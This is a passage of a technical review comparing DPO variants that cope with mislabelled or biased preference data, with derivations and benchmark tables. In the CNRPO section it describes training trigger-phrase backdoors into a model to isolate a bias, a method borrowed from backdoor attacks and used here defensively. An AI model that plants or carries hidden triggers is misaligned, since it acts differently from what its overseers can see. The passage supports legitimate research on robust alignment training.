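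RE-PO can also be combined with other losses. Cao and colleagues applied it to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO (the last two work without a reference policy) and trained Mistral and Llama 3 models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, win rates rose by up to 7.0 percentage points over the standard versions. They also report gains on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by several real annotators. The 7.0-point gain comes from comparing a loss with and without RE-PO, so it does not show how performance changes as labels get worse. Their version of IPO uses a logistic loss, so it lacks the fixed target margin that distinguishes IPO from DPO.

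### FA-DPO: estimating which pairs invite mistakes

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), by Xu and colleagues, ties the error rate to the pair instead of the annotator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FA\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = \sigma(\omega^\top h + \omega_0).$$

The vector $h$ contains the length, perplexity and implicit-reward features of the pair, and a small logistic model learns the weights $\omega$. The weight of a pair in the gradient is

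$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon}\;\sigma(-m).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the DPO weight. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 the update favours the response labelled rejected. If $\varepsilon = 1-\eta_k$, the expression equals RE-PO's weight, so in a single gradient step the two methods differ only in where the error rate comes from.

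Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the language model. With 20% of labels flipped on HH Golden, a dialogue dataset, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how many batches each model trained for before switching.

Xu and colleagues prove that with the correct $\varepsilon$ for every pair, the loss has the same optimum as the ordinary loss on clean labels. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts true preferences. The first result assumes an accurate flip model and the second assumes an accurate policy, so neither shows that the two models will become accurate together.

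The choice of features also limits which errors the method can represent. For each quantity, $h$ contains the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change $h$. The flip model can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that their mistakes favour the longer response. This makes it better suited to errors caused by fatigue than to errors caused by a preference for longer responses.

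### CNRPO: discounting labels that a known bias explains

Content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation (CNRPO), by Afzali and colleagues, requires the developer to name each suspected bias and supply a small auxiliary dataset in which that bias is common. For length bias, they used 7,000 pairs, half of them selected because the chosen response was much longer.

The first stage adds a trigger phrase to the prompts in the auxiliary data and trains the model on that data with DPO. The model learns to show the bias when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. The technique comes from backdoor attacks and lets one model hold several biases, each with its own trigger.

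The second stage trains on the main dataset. Let $h_\pi(x)$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under policy $\pi$, and let $t$ be the trigger. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CNRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x) - \beta\,h_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x) + \alpha\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x+t)\big),$$

and no gradient flows through the last term. If the triggered model also favours the chosen response, the last term is positive and the pair loses weight. If the label contradicts the bias, the pair gains weight. Suppose the other two terms are zero and the last is 1.8 for a pair in which the longer response won and −1.8 for one in which the shorter response won. Their weights are then 0.14 and 0.86.

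The developer does not need to know how many labels are biased, but must tune $\alpha$. Afzali and colleagues used 0.45 for length and 0.1 for harmfulness, with $\beta = 0.5$ for both. The auxiliary data also partly reflects true preferences, so too large an $\alpha$ could remove some of the quality signal along with the bias.

### wDPO and GAPO

Like Dr. DPO, *wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. After the first 30% of training, it selects the pairs with the most negative margins in each batch and mixes in the loss for the reversed label. A budget limits the total correction. A separate step, meant for ambiguous pairs, reduces unusually high losses towards a threshold, by default the 70th percentile of the batch. In an ablation, this step helped more than the label correction.

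GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimisation), introduced in *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then measures how much each pair's margin $M_i$ falls. A pair whose margin falls by $\Gamma_i$ gets the weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Gamma_i)$, which decreases as $\Gamma_i$ grows. Each training step takes about twice as long as under SimPO.

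GAPO's weights are only a weak guide to which labels are wrong. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, most of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth at the end of the first epoch were still correctly labelled. In that fifth, 30% of pairs had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

### Results with random flips

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues with up to 40% of the labels reversed at random. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward.

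| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO also beat conservative DPO and IPO. It led DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40% of pairs flipped, so most of its lead did not depend on the added flips. Wu and colleagues take the 2.6-point lead as a sign that the original labels contain errors.

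Their win rates, based on GPT-4 comparing their responses with the dataset's chosen ones, are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% of pairs flipped, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Reversing labels is unlikely to improve a model, so Dr. DPO's rise probably reflects variation between runs or in the judging.

In the same setting, Cho and colleagues measured 64.9% accuracy for GAPO with 20% of pairs flipped at random and 59.8% with 40% flipped, at most a point above Dr. DPO. Their Dr. DPO figures match those of Wu and colleagues after rounding, which suggests that Cho and colleagues did not rerun Dr. DPO.

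Liu and colleagues tested wDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, again with Pythia-2.8B. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge for win rates and another judge model to measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that led to an unsafe response.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Attack success, no flips | Attack success, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
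| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| wDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that wDPO degrades more gracefully than the other methods, but their results only partly support this. When the share of flipped labels increased from zero to 30%, wDPO's attack success rate rose by 9 points, less than DPO's (12) or Dr. DPO's (15) but more than robust DPO's (8) or IPO's (7). Its win rate fell by 4.8 points, the largest drop of any method tested, while DPO's fell by only 2.4. Both wDPO and Dr. DPO were already far ahead before anyone flipped a label. Natural label errors could explain some of that gap, but the reweighting may also help optimisation in ways unrelated to noise.

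### Results with content-dependent flips

Cho and colleagues repeated their HH experiment with length-dependent flips that made shorter responses look better. The results, again in percentage accuracy, are very different from those with random flips.

| Length-dependent flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
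| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

At 10%, Dr. DPO was 10 points better than DPO, but from 20% it was worse than both DPO and random guessing. GAPO beat DPO up to 30% and tied with it at 40%. DPO's accuracy was lower at 10% than at 20%, so differences of two or three points in this table mean little, but Dr. DPO's reversal is too large to dismiss.

FA-DPO did much better under a different kind of content-dependent noise. Xu and colleagues used a random logistic model to give each pair a flip probability based on its features. They reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, adjusting the model until this flipped the desired share of pairs. The table shows results at 40% flips for DPO, FA-DPO and ROPO, which was the most accurate of the five baselines in every row. Win rates are against the starting model.

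| Data and model | Accuracy: DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| HH Golden, Pythia-1B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 59.0 |

Robust DPO, which assumes random flips, fell to 47.7% accuracy in the first setting, below plain DPO. FA-DPO's accuracy in that setting was only 2.3 points lower than with no added flips. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, win rate rose much less than accuracy, so ranking test pairs better did not always lead to much better writing.

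However, the injected noise suited the method, because the experimenters used logistic models both to generate it and to estimate it. They restricted the estimator to length features to make the test harder, but it still predicted the true flip probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.87, so length explained most of the variation in those probabilities.

Afzali and colleagues tested CNRPO on the length-biased data described earlier, in which a preference for longer answers affected 30% or 50% of the pairs. CNRPO's answers averaged 363 and 352 tokens, shorter than DPO's. Its win rates of 49% and 46% were higher than DPO's but lower than those of robust DPO, whose answers were much longer.

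Conservative DPO is a better comparison because its answers were about as long as CNRPO's, at 366 and 361 tokens. CNRPO's win rates were 15 and 17 points higher, and a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain that difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 150 test prompts.

CNRPO also reduced harmfulness when 5%, 10% or 15% of the data had reversed safety labels. Its harmfulness scores were 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94, while the best baseline at each level scored 3.34, 3.21 and 3.28. When the data contained both biases, CNRPO had the shortest answers and the lowest harmfulness score. Unlike CNRPO, the baselines were given no information about which bias to correct. In the harmfulness tests, a reward model selected the biased auxiliary pairs and apparently also scored the results, which may have helped CNRPO further.

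### How distrust can reinforce a bias

Dr. DPO's formula may explain why it collapses under length-dependent flips. The explanation below is inferred from the published losses, and none of the papers tests it directly.

Every margin starts at zero, so at first the margins can't be used to tell which labels are suspect. If most chosen responses are longer, the first updates train the model to favour length, and the pairs in which the shorter response was chosen are the first to get negative margins. A method that gives less weight to pairs with negative margins then discounts the pairs that could have corrected this bias.

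Suppose 100 pairs have the same difference in length, and the longer response won in 80 of them and the shorter one in 20. A model that has learned only length assigns a margin of $m$ to the 80 pairs and $-m$ to the 20. Initially, the 20 pairs have 20% of the weight under every method in the table. The table's middle column shows their share once $m$ reaches 2, and the last column shows the value of $m$ at which the two groups balance.

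| Method | Weight on the 20 pairs at $m = 2$ | Length margin at balance |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 1.39 |
| RE-PO or FA-DPO, error rate fixed at 10% | 51% | 1.95 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 40% | 2.77 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 20% | none, keeps growing |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 0.5$ | 3% | none, keeps growing |

Under DPO, the exceptions gain influence until they stop the length preference from growing past $m = \log 4$, which corresponds to the true 80% win rate. Every form of discounting in the table raises that limit, and Dr. DPO at its default removes it. After its warm-up, wDPO could go further and reverse the labels on all 20 exceptions, because its default budget covers 30% of the batch.

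This would be the right outcome if the 20 labels were random mistakes, but not if the shorter response really was better in those pairs. Nobody can tell from the labels which is the case, because the data would look the same whether the longer response is better 80% of the time and annotators make no mistakes, or the longer response is always better and annotators are wrong 20% of the time.

If annotators are biased towards longer responses, this method gives less weight to correctly labelled pairs instead of mislabelled ones. The annotators' errors all favour the longer response, so they are all among the 80 pairs that the model treats as reliable, and the 20 that it treats as suspect are all labelled correctly.

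The same ambiguity affects a whole dataset. Reversing every preference and replacing every error rate $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves the FA-DPO loss unchanged, and RE-PO has the same symmetry in its annotator reliabilities $\eta_k$. RE-PO resolves the ambiguity by starting every $\eta_k$ between 0.5 and 1, which in effect assumes that annotators are mostly right.

This also suggests why Dr. DPO helped at 10% length-dependent flips and hurt at 20%. Suppose the longer response won in 60% of the HH pairs, and the experimenters reversed labels only in those pairs. Reversing 10% of all pairs would leave length uninformative, while reversing 20% would make the shorter response the winner in 60%. Giving less weight to the minority, where the longer response still wins, would then protect the bias. The 60% is an assumption, so the explanation needs a test with the actual proportions.

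GAPO may be less affected by the problem because it does not rely on the sign of a pair's margin. In the length-only example, its perturbation weakens the preference for length. That lowers the margins of the 80 pairs whose chosen response is longer and raises those of the 20 whose chosen response is shorter, so GAPO gives the 20 slightly more weight.

FA-DPO succeeded because the flipped labels in its task were concentrated in pairs with recognisable features, and the remaining pairs had mostly correct labels. A policy could learn what makes a response good from the remaining pairs, then apply it to the pairs with those features, where its systematic disagreement with the labels revealed the flips. In the 80/20 case, by contrast, the exceptions have the same length features as the other pairs, so FA-DPO cannot tell them apart.

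A real language model can also learn from features other than length. If it learns early enough why the shorter response was better in the 20 pairs, their margins become positive and the pairs regain their influence. The danger is greatest when the bias is easier to learn than quality and the reweighting is strong. Delaying the reweighting helps only if the model learns something about quality in the meantime.

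### Outside information that changes the outcome

Trusted labels resolve the ambiguity most directly. In the 80/20 case, a careful second judgement of the 20 exceptions would show whether they are mistakes. The developer should also have a sample of the 80 checked, because errors caused by a preference for longer responses would be among them, and checking only the pairs with negative margins would miss those errors.

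Knowing which annotator labeled each pair helps RE-PO when annotators make independent mistakes. If one of five annotators clicks at random, RE-PO can discount all of that person's labels, including those that agree with the model. Without annotator identities, it can only estimate a single reliability for the whole dataset.

Knowing which annotator gave each label does not help when most annotators share the bias. Suppose four annotators always choose the longer response, and a fifth always chooses the shorter one because it is better in all of that annotator's pairs. RE-PO can fit these labels perfectly by treating the longer response as always better, the four annotators as always right and the fifth as always wrong. The fifth annotator's estimated reliability would then be below one half, so training would reverse that annotator's correct labels.

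Knowing the source of the bias changes which pairs lose weight. CNRPO discounts labels that the bias can explain, in this example the 80. If the triggered model contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the sigmoid for each of those pairs and −1.39 for each exception, the initial weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Each group then has a total weight of 16, so the model learns no preference for length. A larger $\alpha$ would teach the model to prefer short answers, so the developer needs some trusted pairs to tune $\alpha$.

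## Correcting a bias that can be named

CNRPO has to learn a bias from examples before discounting it. A developer who can measure the biased feature directly has simpler options. Length is the easiest case because measuring it only requires counting tokens. For features that are harder to measure, a developer can add pairs of equally good responses that differ in the feature, without changing the DPO loss.

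### Why DPO margins depend on length

A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. The implicit reward is therefore also a sum. If $\delta(y)$ is the average log-ratio per token between the trained model and the reference policy, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens, the margin is

$$m = \beta\big(|y_w|\,\delta(y_w) - |y_l|\,\delta(y_l)\big).$$

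Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises by 0.2, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the log-probabilities fall by 0.01 instead, the margin falls by 0.2.

Length also enters through the decision to stop. In a toy model that ends its response after any token with a fixed probability $s$, a response of $n$ tokens contains $n-1$ decisions to continue and one to stop. The two stopping terms in a pair cancel, which leaves

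$$m_{\text{length}} = \beta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\,\log\frac{1-s}{1-s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

When chosen responses are longer, DPO lowers $s$. If the average response grows from 300 tokens to 600, the length part of the margin on the pair with 400-token and 200-token responses is 0.033. Even a model that never stopped would reach only 0.067. DPO reduces a pair's weight only as its margin grows, so here the weights hardly change and training keeps pushing the model towards longer answers.

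### Three corrections for length

Park and colleagues proposed an explicit length margin in 2024, one of the remedies that *Style-Debiased DPO* lists. The idea is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it is 200 tokens shorter.

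In a log-linear policy with length as one of its features, the penalty lowers the length weight by exactly $\alpha/\beta$ from its DPO value and leaves the other weights unchanged, because the added term has the same form as a weight on length. In the two-feature example, DPO gives weights of 0.458 on accuracy and 0.208 on length (in units of $2/\beta$). A penalty of 0.417 per unit of length brings the length weight to zero, but the accuracy weight stays at 0.458, while a model trained without the length feature would reach 0.5.

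The developer has to tune $\alpha$, and too large a value produces a preference for short answers. The same value applies to every prompt, whether the user wants a tutorial or a one-word reply. Features that accompany length, such as section headings, keep the weight they had.

SamPO, by Lu and colleagues (also 2024), equalises the number of tokens instead. It draws as many token positions at random from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and adds up the log-ratios at those positions only. On average its margin is

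$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \beta\,\min\big(|y_w|,|y_l|\big)\,\big(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big).$$

In length-normalised DPO, the margin is simply $\beta(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l))$. SimPO also averages over tokens, but uses no reference policy and subtracts a target gap $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

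Sampling and averaging both cancel a change that affects every token equally, but in the toy model neither removes the incentive to stop later. Each response has one end token, which makes up 1/200 of the shorter response and 1/400 of the longer one. Making that token less probable therefore lowers the average log-probability of the shorter response more. The table shows how two changes affect the margin when the 400-token response is the chosen one. The table uses $\beta = 30$ for length-normalised DPO to put it on a similar scale, since the average response has 300 tokens.

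| Change during training | DPO | SamPO | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of every token rises by 0.01 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Average length grows from 300 to 600 tokens | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.052 |

Leaving the end token out of the calculation would bring the last two entries in the bottom row to zero. These figures come from the toy model, not an experiment, but they suggest that a developer should measure output length even after normalising the loss.

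A drawback of averaging is that a wrong date in a 400-token answer affects the loss half as much as the same mistake in a 200-token answer. If the other response has 200 tokens, SamPO leaves the wrong date out of the loss half the time. Neither method corrects biases other than length, which is why the length-normalised runs by Curci and colleagues still failed on data from a single pair of generators.

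### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues change the data but not the loss. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and randomly label one response in each tie as chosen. For example, a hotel review that says "excellent service, prime location" could be tied with one that makes the same points at greater length.

Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but the DPO loss is curved. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the longer response in a tie. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its slope are

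$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(m) + \ell(-m)\big], \qquad \tfrac12\tanh\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big).$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model favors neither response. If the model favors the longer response by a margin of 2, a label that agrees has a gradient weight of 0.12 and a label that disagrees has 0.88, so training reduces the preference on average. Since the responses are equally good, the margin can only come from the model's weights on spurious features, and training changes only those.

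The same argument in matrix form uses the average feature difference $\mu$ and the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ from the equilibrium equation. Random labels make the average difference in the ties zero. They don't affect the second moments, because reversing a label changes the sign of both factors in each product. With no difference in core features, the ties contribute

$$\Sigma^{\text{tie}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \Sigma^{\text{tie}}_{ss} \end{pmatrix}.$$

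If ties make up a share $q$ of the training pairs, the equilibrium becomes

$$\big[(1-q)\,\Sigma + q\,\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\big]\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}(1-q)\,\mu.$$

Ties act like a penalty on the squared spurious weights, with no penalty on the core weights. For one core and one spurious feature, scaled as before, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\tilde\theta^\star_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - c\,\mu_c}{1 - c^2 + t}, \qquad t = \frac{q\,v}{1-q},$$

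where $v$ is the mean squared difference in the spurious feature within ties. The numerator is the surplus length that accuracy does not explain, 0.2 in the example. Ties leave it unchanged and enlarge the denominator, so they shrink the bias without eliminating it.

| Share of ties | Mean squared length difference in ties | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Odds factor for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
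| 0 | – | 0.458 | 0.208 | 65 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.463 | 0.187 | 42 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.471 | 0.144 | 18 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.480 | 0.102 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.493 | 0.034 | 2.0 |

The last column applies to two equally accurate responses that differ by one unit of length, at $\beta = 0.1$. Adding as many ties as ordinary pairs halves the weight on length, and ties with larger differences in length reduce it much more. The weight on accuracy rises towards 0.5 because the model depends less on length.

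The labels on ties have to be balanced. If an annotator always marks the longer response in a tie as chosen, the average difference is no longer zero and the ties add to the bias. The correction also depends on the shape of the loss. Under the sigmoid loss used in ROPO and SymPO, the losses for the two possible labels always add up to 1, so a randomly labelled tie has no effect on training on average. A developer who switches to a purely symmetric loss to tolerate random flips can therefore no longer use ties to correct a spurious feature.

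### What the theorem guarantees

Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on spurious features in log-linear policies with any number of features. The proof assumes small margins, ties that match exactly on the core features, and random labels. It also assumes that mixing in ties does not strengthen the overall push towards the spurious features, which could in principle happen if they are correlated with the core features. This stability condition holds automatically when core and spurious features are uncorrelated. With a single spurious feature, the formula above shows that its weight shrinks even without this condition.

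The theorem limits the combined contribution of all the spurious features to the margins, but the weight on one of them can still grow. Suppose length and bulleted lists predict the label equally well, with an average difference of 0.3 each and a correlation term of 0.8 between them, and neither correlates with accuracy. DPO gives each a weight of 0.167. Adding an equal number of ties that vary only in length, with a mean squared difference of 1, reduces the weight on length to 0.044 but raises the weight on lists, which the ties hold fixed, to 0.265. A set of ties should therefore vary in several surface features, including any that usually accompany the one the developer wants to correct.

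Exact equality in accuracy between tied responses is less important. If their accuracy differs by a mean square of 0.1, and the difference is unrelated to length, the weight on accuracy under the 50% mixture falls from 0.480 to 0.435 and the weight on length rises from 0.102 to 0.106. Moya and colleagues simulated the same amount of mismatch with a spurious variance of 5 in the ties, and near-ties still sharply reduced the spurious weights.

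### Ties in neural networks and language models

Ties only partly corrected the neural network described earlier. Its accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they conflicted fell from about 70 points to 45, so it still relied on those features considerably. Each tie in this experiment kept the core features the same and reversed the sign of every spurious one, a much cleaner contrast than anyone could produce by editing text.

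In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues tested the effect of ties on a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary pairs, then repeated the training with enough ties to make up 30% of the data. Each tie compared two hotels of nearly equal value. In "informative" ties, one hotel, picked at random, had the best values for all the irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, these details followed the small remaining difference in value. Two more runs mixed the two types. The table gives accuracy in percent.

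| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Adding informative ties to the training data raised accuracy on the reversed test set by more than 22 points without lowering it on the original distribution. The extra data cannot explain the whole gain, because adding the same number of non-informative ties helped less.

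The model with informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. A small remaining reliance on the irrelevant details could explain this. When the correlation is reversed, the details vary inversely with the hotel's value, so two hotels of nearly equal value also have nearly equal details. A model that gives more weight to value than to the details still ranks them correctly. With no correlation, two hotels of nearly equal value can have very different details, and even a small weight on the details can change the model's choice. The drop from 92.4% to 82.9% is therefore the better sign that some reliance remains.

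Even a small share of ties improved accuracy substantially. In a separate series with five random seeds, accuracy on the reversed test set rose from 64.1% with no ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% at 50%. The results also varied less between seeds as the share of ties grew.

An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added pairs of similar quality to DPO training for translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed the tied pair. Adding the tied pairs kept the trained model closer to the reference policy and lowered performance at almost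 every distance from it.

Their ties differ from those of Moya and colleagues. The translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score was always labelled as chosen, so the labels were not random. Nobody selected the pairs for a contrast in spurious features, either. In the summarisation data, the tied pair for each prompt was the one with the smallest margin under a DPO-trained model, so that model already scored the two summaries almost equally. The tests also measured ordinary task performance, with no shift in a spurious feature, so they could show whether ties hurt performance but not whether they bring their main benefit. Ties may still hurt performance for developers who add arbitrary close calls to their data.

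Chen and colleagues avoided the drop in performance by treating ties as a separate outcome. Their first variant uses the Rao–Kupper model, in which an annotator declares a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold $a$. The probability of a win becomes $\sigma(m - a)$, and the probability of a tie is highest at $m = 0$. They set $a = \log 3$, so that two equal responses tie half the time. The second variant, based on a model by Davidson, also pulls the margins of ties towards zero. Unlike tie training, both variants require tied pairs to be labelled and the loss function to be modified.

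### Choosing which ties to use

A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect, so selecting ties at random wastes some of the training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out how much a small amount of training on each tie would reduce the spurious part of the margins. The reduction depends on the model's margin on the tie and on how the tie's spurious differences line up with the model's current reliance on spurious features. Computing it exactly requires the curvature of the loss and a gradient for every tie.

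Their cheaper rule ranks ties by the absolute size of the margin alone, which requires only the probabilities of the two responses. They prove that the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to

$$m\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big),$$

so a margin of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as a margin of 0.5. The proof assumes that the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary pairs. It also covers only the first-order effect of small additions. Two similar ties overlap, because training on one reduces the margin of the other, and the ranking ignores this.

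The developer first trains a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs. They then make candidate ties by changing the spurious features of chosen responses, compute each tie's margin under the trained model, and keep the ties with the largest margins. Finally, they start again from the original model and train it on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

In log-linear simulations, 100 ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 random ones. Moya and colleagues then tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. For a version of the hotel task, they made ties by replacing seven irrelevant fields in the better hotel's profile with those from another hotel. The second task used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safe response was always correct, but it usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the reversed test set. Each tie in this task paired a safe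 response with a copy stripped of its emojis.

| Accuracy on the reversed test set | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The margin rule needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to exceed the accuracy of 750 randomly chosen ones. It matched the more computationally demanding ranking on hotels and beat it on emojis. The advantage narrowed as the number of ties grew, because every method eventually uses the whole pool.

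In both tasks, the ties are certain to be real because the edits change only irrelevant material. With natural responses, one response in a supposed tie may be clearly better. A well-trained model will then give it a large margin, so the margin rule will pick the pair and training will weaken a correct preference. These experiments don't cover that risk, but a developer can reduce it by having people check the selected ties. Checking 500 pairs takes much less work than checking the whole pool, and this may be a bigger saving than the reduction in training time, since the method already requires one extra DPO run.

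### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

*Style-Debiased DPO* uses ties that already exist in the data. It aims to help a model that has learned new facts from a collection of documents recall them more reliably. Each chosen response is a reference answer, and each rejected response is the model's own answer to the same question. When the model already knows many of the facts, most rejected answers are correct and differ from the reference only in length, format and wording, but DPO still lowers their probability.

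A judge model scores how far the rejected response agrees with the facts, from 0 to 1. Pairs below 0.5 contain a factual difference, and the method trains on them as usual. Let $p$ be their share. The method reverses the remaining pairs and gives them the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At the first step, every pair has the same DPO weight of one half. If the style difference is the same throughout the dataset, the ordinary pairs push towards the reference style in proportion to $p$, and the reversed pairs push away from it in proportion to $w(1-p)$, which equals $p$. These two effects cancel, and the factual signal remains. Dropping the style-only pairs would not achieve this, because the ordinary pairs would still teach the style.

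In practice the loss also penalizes the model if a correct rejected answer becomes less probable than under the reference policy. The margin has to exclude the end token. Otherwise the reversed pairs, which are the majority, also lower the probability of the end token after every reference answer, and the model repeats itself endlessly.

The cancellation applies to the average gradient at the start of training. In the two-feature example, suppose half the pairs are ordinary and half differ only in length, with the same average difference of 0.3 and mean squared difference of 1. Then $w = 1$, the average length differences cancel, and the equilibrium equations are

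$$\theta_c + 0.2\,\theta_s = 0.5, \qquad 0.2\,\theta_c + 2\,\theta_s = 0.$$

The solution is 0.510 for accuracy and −0.051 for length. The model slightly prefers the shorter of two equally accurate answers because leakage remains. Accuracy alone would make the chosen responses 0.1 units longer on average, and the method cancels this justified difference along with the surplus. A weight of two thirds would have made the length value exactly zero, but finding that weight requires knowing how length and accuracy correlate. The table compares the corrections in this example.

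| Correction | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Odds factor for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0.458 | 0.208 | 65 |
| Length term, ideal $\alpha$ | 0.458 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal number of ties, random labels | 0.480 | 0.102 | 7.7 |
| Equal number of style-only pairs, reversed | 0.510 | −0.051 | 0.36 |

The last two rows could use the same pairs with different labels. Reversal corrects more strongly because it uses the direction of the style difference, but that also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge overlooks a factual error in a rejected response, reversal trains the model towards the error, while a random label does so only half the time. The danger grows with $p$, because a reversed pair has a weight of 0.18 at $p = 0.15$ but 4 at $p = 0.8$.

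### How style-debiased DPO compares with DPO and SamPO

The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct after further training on synthetic text about 265 stories and articles. The model then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, without seeing the texts. About two thirds of the 52,582 preference pairs differed only in style. Each row below gives the best checkpoint's accuracy in percent.

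| Preference training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21 |
| DPO | 56.53 |
| IPO | 55.68 |
| KTO | 56.05 |
| SamPO | 57.32 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17 |

DPO scored 1.5 to 3.8 points below style-debiased DPO across the three learning rates tested. Filtering out pairs whose rejected answer was correct did not solve the problem, since the best of nine combinations of filter and learning rate scored only 0.58 points above the untrained baseline. This supports the argument that a developer has to counteract the style signal, not just remove the pairs that carry no other signal.

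In a direct test of the reversal, removing the reversed pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 56.61% to 55.82%, when the learning rate was the same. The full method reached 59.17% at half that learning rate, so comparing that result with 55.82% mixes the effect of the reversal with that of the learning rate.

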